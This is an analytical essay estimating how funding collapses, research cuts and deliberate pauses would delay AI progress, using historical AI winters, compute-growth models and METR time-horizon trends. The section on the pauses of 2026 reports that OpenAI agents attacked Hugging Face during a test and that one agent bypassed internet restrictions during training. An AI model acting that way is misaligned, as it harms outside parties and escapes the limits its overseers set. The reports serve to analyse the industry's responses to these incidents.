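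In the 1960s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded AI laboratories with few conditions. After Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, the agency became more selective. In 1971 it started a five-year programme on speech recognition that cost about $15 million. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about 1,000 words, which met the programme's main target. But it accepted only a narrow range of sentences and ran much slower than people speak. DARPA didn't fund a follow-up, and its support for speech research stayed low until the mid-1980s. IBM kept its own speech group, which developed the statistical methods that later became standard.

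The collapse of the Lisp machine market was commercial. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations ran Lisp about as well for much less money, and demand for the specialized machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. Companies were also finding that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were costly to maintain. DARPA's new managers cut its AI projects around the same time, and the field didn't fully recover until well into the 1990s. Lisp and the expert systems that were worth their cost survived, and researchers kept working on neural networks, the basis of today's leading models.

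These cases suggest that AI can lose most of its funding in a country or a subfield for about a decade, but they don't show that each winter delayed AI by a decade. Translation and speech recognition improved greatly once researchers had far more data and faster computers, so more funding in the 1970s might have achieved little. But some of the cancelled work might have led to better methods sooner, and there is no way to test either possibility.

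### Who paid for the hardware

Hardware kept improving during the AI winters because AI researchers were a tiny part of the market. Banks, airlines and governments bought mainframes, and later offices and households bought personal computers. The decade of fastest improvement in Nordhaus's table, 1985–95, includes the collapse of the Lisp machine market, which cheap general-purpose computers helped to cause.

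Cheaper hardware didn't automatically give AI researchers more computing power. Hans Moravec observed in 1998 that their programs had run on machines of about one million instructions per second from the 1960s until around 1990. Computing power per dollar grew exponentially over that period, but researchers with small budgets bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

AI also benefited from chips that other customers had paid for. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained it in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

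This protection is much weaker now. In the year to January 2016, video games brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue and data centres about 7 per cent. In the year to January 2025, data centres brought in 88 per cent. If AI companies stopped buying, Nvidia would lose most of the income that pays for its next designs. Makers of the fast memory that sits next to AI chips would have the same problem.

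The factories that make the chips have a broader range of customers. In 2024 smartphones still accounted for about a third of sales at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and Apple has often been the first large customer for its new processes. Transistors would therefore probably keep improving after an AI crash, though perhaps more slowly. Earlier AI winters suggest that price-performance could keep improving through a collapse in AI funding. They offer little evidence about training compute, which depends on AI companies' own spending and could fall much faster in a squeeze like the one that hit AI borrowers in late 2026.

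The old cuts also hit government programmes worth millions of dollars, and the field had few paying customers. AI companies now have large revenues, which could keep research going after investors leave. But their costs are also large, and no earlier case shows whether revenues or costs would shrink faster in a crash. The AI winters are also hard to treat as independent tests, since the same few agencies funded much of the field.

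### Cuts to public research

Governments also pay for basic research that companies later use. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined all significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies. To separate the effects of research from those of the economy, they used the historical record to classify the changes by why they happened. They found that more nondefence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity, with an estimated return of 140 to 210 per cent. In a 2024 article, *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, they attribute to government-funded research about a quarter of postwar productivity growth in business and a quarter of the slowdown in that growth since the late 1960s.

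Public research spending raises productivity slowly. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens modelled the effect of Congress fully funding the research increases it authorised in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Productivity would start to rise within a few years and would be 0.2 to 0.4 per cent higher after seven years or more. If cuts lower productivity at a similar speed, most of the damage would also appear years after the budget vote.

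The Trump administration tried to make such cuts in 2025. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), the administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed about 40 per cent less for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 56 per cent less for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science and engineering, including computer science. The administration also cancelled NIH grants with an estimated $3.3 billion still to pay out, about 7 per cent of the agency's yearly budget.

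The Brennan Center reports that Congress largely refused the cuts proposed for 2026, and that a federal appeals court ruled against the administration's general funding freeze in March 2026. But the administration has again requested deep cuts for 2027, of 13 per cent at the NIH and 55 per cent at the NSF. Uncertainty can itself do damage, because researchers who don't know whether their grants will continue may hire fewer students and avoid long projects.

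Forecasts of what large cuts would do differ widely. ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025) estimates that a 20 per cent cut in federal research would cost the US between $717 billion and nearly $1.5 trillion over ten years, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the economy's output in that time. American University's *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding* finds that a 25 per cent cut would lower output by about as much as the Great Recession did, around 4 per cent.

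Part of the gap comes from the period each estimate covers. ITIF adds up losses over the first ten years, when many have yet to appear, while American University estimates long-run losses. The estimates also depend on the return to research, for which ITIF cites published figures of 30 to 100 per cent. Both estimates are for cuts much larger than those that have taken effect. There is also no recent American example of a deep, lasting cut to civilian science. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when the US reduced its deficit in recent decades, it mostly cut defence research and largely spared or even increased the rest.

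Private companies would replace only part of the lost research. American University (2025) cites an estimate that research is worth two to four times as much to society as to whoever funds it, so companies have too little reason to fund it all. AI developers pay for their own models and chips, and losing NSF grants wouldn't cancel a data centre due to open in 2027. But after deep cuts, fewer people would train as researchers, and companies would have fewer basic results to build on. These cuts would therefore have little effect on forecasts for 2028 but could matter for Kurzweil's date of 2045.

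## How long a delay an interruption would cause

Deep cuts to university research might not begin to slow AI for a decade, while stopping a training run delays a company immediately. The length of the delay depends on which input an interruption reduces, for how long, and whether that input later returns to its old path. The smallest published estimates assume that the input does return to that path.

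### A halt, a cut and a slowdown

A quantity that doubles every D months takes T = D × log₂(L/Q) months to rise from Q to L. A halt of H months adds H months. If the quantity drops once to a fraction f of its level and then resumes growing at its old rate, the delay is D × log₂(1/f) months, so a drop to half adds one doubling time and a drop to a quarter adds two. A lasting slowdown to a share s of the old growth rate lengthens T to T/s, so halving the growth rate doubles the remaining time.

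For example, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how many months that would take at the recent doubling time of about four months and at the 2019–2025 doubling time of seven months.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 13.5 | 23.7 |
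| Complete halt for one year | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| One-off cut to half | 17.5 | 30.7 |
| Growth rate halved for good | 27.1 | 47.4 |

The delay from the halt or the cut doesn't depend on how far away the target is. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings above 16 hours, and a cut to half on the way there still adds only four months on the faster trend or seven on the slower one. But a lasting slowdown delays distant targets more. Halving the growth rate adds about 28 months to the wait for a working year on the faster trend and 49 months on the slower one.

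When growth is fast, a one-off loss causes only a short delay. Even a cut of nine-tenths sets growth back by only 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months on the faster trend and 23 months on the slower one. A crash can delay the forecast date by a decade only if it also keeps growth slow afterwards.

In the row for the one-off cut, the horizon itself falls by half. A developer that loses half its chips would lose less than half its horizon, because it keeps its algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, effective compute doubles every 2.9 months. Losing half the chips then causes a delay of about three months at first. The delay could eventually reach five months, the doubling time of compute alone, because the developer also has fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

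### Ten years of half-funded research

A 2014 discussion on the online forum LessWrong produced a surprisingly small estimate of the delay. It began with *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, a post about whether customers would keep paying for exponential improvement. The post argues that knowledge survives a fall in the demand that paid for it. When fewer people fly between two cities, the airline moves its planes elsewhere and fares rise again, but a cheaper way to make chips remains available even if sales collapse. Although the technology bubble of 1998–2001 rested on false premises, it permanently lowered the price of chips and Internet infrastructure.

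On this view, a slump can stall progress but doesn't undo it. The post treats a recovery in demand as less certain. A 270-megabyte disk in the 1990s filled up with ordinary documents and a few games, while the owner of a 500-gigabyte disk in 2013 had little reason to buy a larger one.

One reader replied that even a long slump would cause little delay. In the reader's scenario, the world halves the share of its income spent on computer research, invests the money in other technology, infrastructure and education for ten years, and then restores the old share. If the resources available for research double every decade, the reader calculated, computing would reach its expected 2044 level in 2045, and the Singularity would come about 1.75 years late.

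The arithmetic is roughly right if progress depends on total spending to date. If planned spending is one unit in the first decade, it is two units in the second and four in the third. Halving the first decade's budget loses half a unit. By year 20 the world spends about 0.28 units a year, so it needs 1.7 years to make up the loss. By year 30 it spends 0.55 units a year and needs only 0.9 years. The reader's figure of 1.75 years is therefore about right for a target 20 years away, and the figure of one year is about right for a target 30 years away.

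The next table compares this result with the results under two other assumptions. In the middle column, the research share never recovers. In the last column, the share of income spent on research each year sets the speed of progress that year, so the larger budgets of later decades can't make up for lost time.

| Years to the target | Delay if total spending counts and the share recovers | Delay if total spending counts and the share stays halved | Delay if each year's share sets that year's progress |
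|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 years | 5.8 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 1.7 years | 8.1 years | 5 years |
| 30 | 0.9 years | 9.1 years | 5 years |

The delay is small because later budgets are much larger than the lost money, and because the research share returns to its old level at once. If budgets stayed flat, the delay would be five years, even if progress depends on total spending. The reader assumed growth of about 7 per cent a year, but the world economy has grown at closer to 3 per cent in recent decades. At 3 per cent, the delay is 3.1 years for a target 20 years away and 2.3 years for one 30 years away.

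The same reasoning gives an absurdly short delay for AI companies. If their spending grows 3.4-fold a year, halving it for one year would delay a target three years away by only nine days. But this assumes that spending would double overnight when the year ended, on top of its normal growth. After a financial crash, lenders would have to supply that extra money when they had just lost some of their own.

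The reader also suggested that computing might attract extra money after a slump, because easy discoveries would still be waiting to be made. That could happen, but the 2014 post gives a reason to doubt it. Investors respond to the profits they expect over the next few years, so the prospect of a distant Singularity isn't enough to bring them back if earlier products don't sell.

### From compute growth to the time horizon

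A more careful estimate appeared in November 2025 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. They asked what would happen to METR's trend if developers kept buying chips but increased their compute more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of algorithms. Effective compute is A × C, and F converts it into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent β is positive, so each further percentage gain in algorithms is harder than the last, while λ determines how much additional experiments help.

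The second equation is closely related to the LessWrong reader's assumption. Adding up its small steps shows that the level of algorithms depends only on the running total of E^λ, which is the total compute ever used for experiments when λ = 1. Algorithms that have fallen behind their usual path can therefore catch up. If experimental compute returns to its old level, they improve faster than before, because the easier discoveries are still there. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the growth rate of algorithms gets halfway back to its long-run value within months, because compute is growing so quickly.

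If compute for experiments keeps growing more slowly, however, algorithms slow down too. For A to grow at a steady percentage rate, the help from extra experiments has to balance the growing difficulty of discoveries. This happens when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Doubling effective compute raises the horizon by some percentage, and in principle that percentage could change as AI improves. But the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In the model, both can be steady only if each doubling of effective compute has the same proportional effect. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then

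growth of Y = c × growth of research compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. This is the lasting slowdown in the first table, and it would take the horizon 27 or 47 months to rise from 16 hours to a working month.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this result on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mostly in training compute. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope.

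One shared slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each group of results. The largest models fell somewhat short of the line, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the biggest ones. Adjusting for this raised the variation explained to 95 per cent. The slope implies that, with unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

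This is moderate evidence that compute lengthens the horizon in a regular way. The test covers only two families and leaves out changes in algorithms, so it doesn't address the second equation. The claim that a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress therefore comes from the model, not from this test.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

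The delay is longer at 80% reliability because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given date, so it has further to rise and more of that rise happens after the slowdown begins. For the same reason, the delay grows if extra compute becomes less useful. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen results, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability was delayed by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

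### The forecast a year later

Progress has already outpaced the old trend. By November 2026 the horizon had reportedly reached about a working week. Reaching a month would take two more doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. That could happen in mid-2027, before the slowdown in compute described in the forecast, in which case the slowdown wouldn't delay this milestone.

A slowdown would still delay more distant milestones. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 23 months after November 2026. Halving its growth rate at the start of 2028 would add about nine months. This delay is much shorter than the same slowdown would cause in the original forecast, because the faster trend covers more of the distance before 2028. These estimates assume that a month or a year of work poses no special difficulty for AI, which METR's data can't yet show.

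The acceleration is also evidence that time-horizon growth isn't strictly proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. A seven-month doubling time corresponds to about 3.3-fold growth a year, and a four-month doubling time to eightfold growth. If compute alone had caused the faster horizon growth, compute growth would have had to rise about as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Reasoning training and changes in METR's tasks may each explain part of the difference. Either way, horizon growth sped up without a matching acceleration in compute, so a slowdown in compute might not slow it in full proportion.

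OpenAI's spending plans have also grown. The report behind the forecast described a computing bill of about $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030, according to CNBC. If the two totals covered the same years and uses, compute would be about 1.7 times as high, less than one doubling. By the rule for one-off changes, this would bring the horizon forward by less than one doubling time of compute. Later dates would move further only if compute also grew faster after 2030. OpenAI's difficulty in raising money that autumn makes the larger plan less certain.

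The model also leaves out self-improving software by design. In the model, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute permits, so ten million AI systems choosing the experiments would make no more progress than ten researchers. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until a "software-only singularity" begins, if one does, so it isn't evidence against the intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson describe.

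An appendix adds human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In the same equation, AI could offset much more of the slowdown by adding to the research workforce. If compute had been growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, the effective workforce would have to grow about eightfold a year afterwards to keep the horizon on its old trend. Hiring people can't sustain that rate for long, but automated researchers might if they can do the work of human ones and the developer has the chips to run them.

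### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning, which includes reasoning training, rewards a model for successful actions. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

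OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

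These pauses were too short and too narrow to change a long-range forecast by much. If the two-week pause in August had stopped all progress at OpenAI, it would have delayed progress there by two weeks. With a four-month doubling time, that would lower the horizon by about 8 per cent, far less than METR can detect. The company actually stopped only some of its training, and the construction of data centres didn't depend on those runs. Shelving a release makes customers wait longer for the model, but the developer already has it and has learned from making it.

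Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a longer delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, hoping to gain an "extra year or two". The next table shows how much growth from a 16-hour horizon would have to slow to delay a one-month horizon by that long.

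| Extra time | New doubling time if it was 4 months | New doubling time if it was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 7.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Two years | 11.1 months | 14.1 months |

A one-year delay would require growth to slow from the recent trend to roughly its 2019–2025 pace. That would be a large change for competing companies, but they wouldn't have to stop. If the slowdown began only after the horizon had passed a week, growth would have to be slower still to cause the same delay.

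Companies that slow down together lose less ground to their rivals than a company that slows down alone. If only the leading laboratory pauses, the date of the first very capable AI depends on how fast the others can continue. That date might hardly change if a rival is a month behind and has its own ideas and chips, but it could change more if the rival mainly copies the leader.

### A pause in which the chips keep coming

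Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a much longer halt. It comes at the start of a period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, according to

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^½.

K is the developer's compute and x is the share of it used to make AI more capable. The rest serves customers or goes into safety research. The factor φ(F) measures how much AI helps with research, and rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

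Compute doubles every six months in the main example, so research capacity doubles once a year. Without a pause, the leader finishes in 18 months. If it pauses capability research but keeps adding chips, it restarts with far more compute than it had before. The table shows the result for pauses of different lengths.

| Length of the halt | Compute at the restart | Time from restart to finish | Net delay |
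|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A three-year halt thus delays the finish by less than two years, from month 18 to month 39.6. If four times the compute quadrupled the pace, the delay would be about 19 months. Catching up can't reduce the delay below 18 months, because the leader can't finish before it restarts. By the same equation, a halt would have to last about 23 months to delay the finish by one year and 39 months to delay it by two.

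The result depends on compute growing throughout the halt. If the leader stopped adding chips as well, it would still need 18 months after restarting, so a three-year halt would delay it by three years. Gan acknowledges that a pause could change companies' reasons to invest, which the model doesn't include. Most of the other numbers are also assumptions, and several, including the 18 months, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The table therefore illustrates how a pause might work rather than predicting how long one would delay AI.

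A rival also affects the result. In the model, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has fewer of these ideas left to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. After catching up, it advances at only about 13 per cent of the leader's normal pace. The leader therefore still finishes first after a three-year halt, although the follower is ahead for part of that time. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months.

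A joint pause also becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate. Suppose two countries stop capability research, and the follower secretly restarts. If it restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it restarts after a year of growing compute, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's AI improved during the pause. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the breach and respond, so both countries have to spend more on monitoring.

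In Gan's main example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can keep the agreement until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they never sign it. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating, but they suggest that deliberate delay has a limit, because the longer a pause lasts, the more progress both sides could make quickly by leaving it. A pause that ends early would delay AI less than planned.

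### Catching up after an interruption

In Gan's equation, the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues, and the LessWrong calculation, progress depends on a running total of research effort, and later effort is larger because budgets or compute have grown. Lost time is easy to make up if that growth continues during the interruption, but hard to make up if the interruption stops it.

A ban on large training runs could cause almost no lasting delay if developers kept building data centres and testing algorithms on small models. At the growth rates used above, they would have 17.5 times as much effective compute for their next large run after a one-year ban. The slope from Llama and Qwen implies that this much extra compute would make the horizon 3.7 times as long. Capability would stay flat for a year, then jump back to the old trend once that run finished. A milestone due during the ban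 would come late, but one due two years after it ended might arrive on time.

The recovery would be incomplete for several reasons. Researchers might need the largest models to learn which ideas work at full scale, and without better AI assistants their own work would go more slowly. Safety rules could remain after the ban and limit the size of the next training run. A developer that had used its new chips to serve customers might be reluctant to take them back for training.

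A funding crash would leave AI companies with fewer resources for catching up. The ideas would survive, as they did in the AI winters, and companies might keep researchers while cancelling data centres. But they would lack the chips they would otherwise have bought. If spending then grew at its old rate from a lower level, it would stay below its old path, as after any one-off cut. To return to that path, it would have to grow faster than before, at least for a while.

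A deliberate pause could also cut funding. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. If a pause destroyed that optimism, companies would find it harder to sell shares or borrow, and they might never get the chips they need to catch up. A planned one-year delay could then last much longer. If investors instead saw the pause as brief and kept funding construction, the delay could be only a few months.

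The last table lists the estimates and the assumptions behind them. Where it gives two figures for the time horizon, one is for a doubling time of four months and the other for seven months.

| Interruption | Input affected | Main assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt for one year | all inputs | growth resumes at its old rate and nothing accumulates meanwhile | 12 months |
| One-off cut to half | the inputs behind the time horizon | the horizon falls by half, then grows at its old rate | 4 or 7 months |
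| Loss of half the chips | training compute | compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold | about 3 months, rising to 5 if experiments suffer |
| Lasting halving of the growth rate | research compute | horizon growth is proportional to compute growth | 13.5 or 23.7 months for one-month tasks, 28 or 49 for one-year tasks |
| Half-funded computer research for ten years | research budgets | total spending counts, budgets double each decade and the old share returns | 1.7 years for a target 20 years away, 0.9 for one 30 years away |
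| Half-funded computer research for ten years | research budgets | each year's share of income sets that year's progress | 5 years |
| Slower growth in OpenAI's compute after 2028 | research compute | the seven-month trend holds until then and software doesn't improve itself | about 4 years for one-month tasks at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 | reinforcement learning before release | all other work stops too | at most 2 weeks |
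| Three-year halt in Gan's model | capability research | compute keeps doubling every six months | 21.6 months |
| Three-year halt without new chips | capability research and compute | growth resumes from the old level | 36 months |
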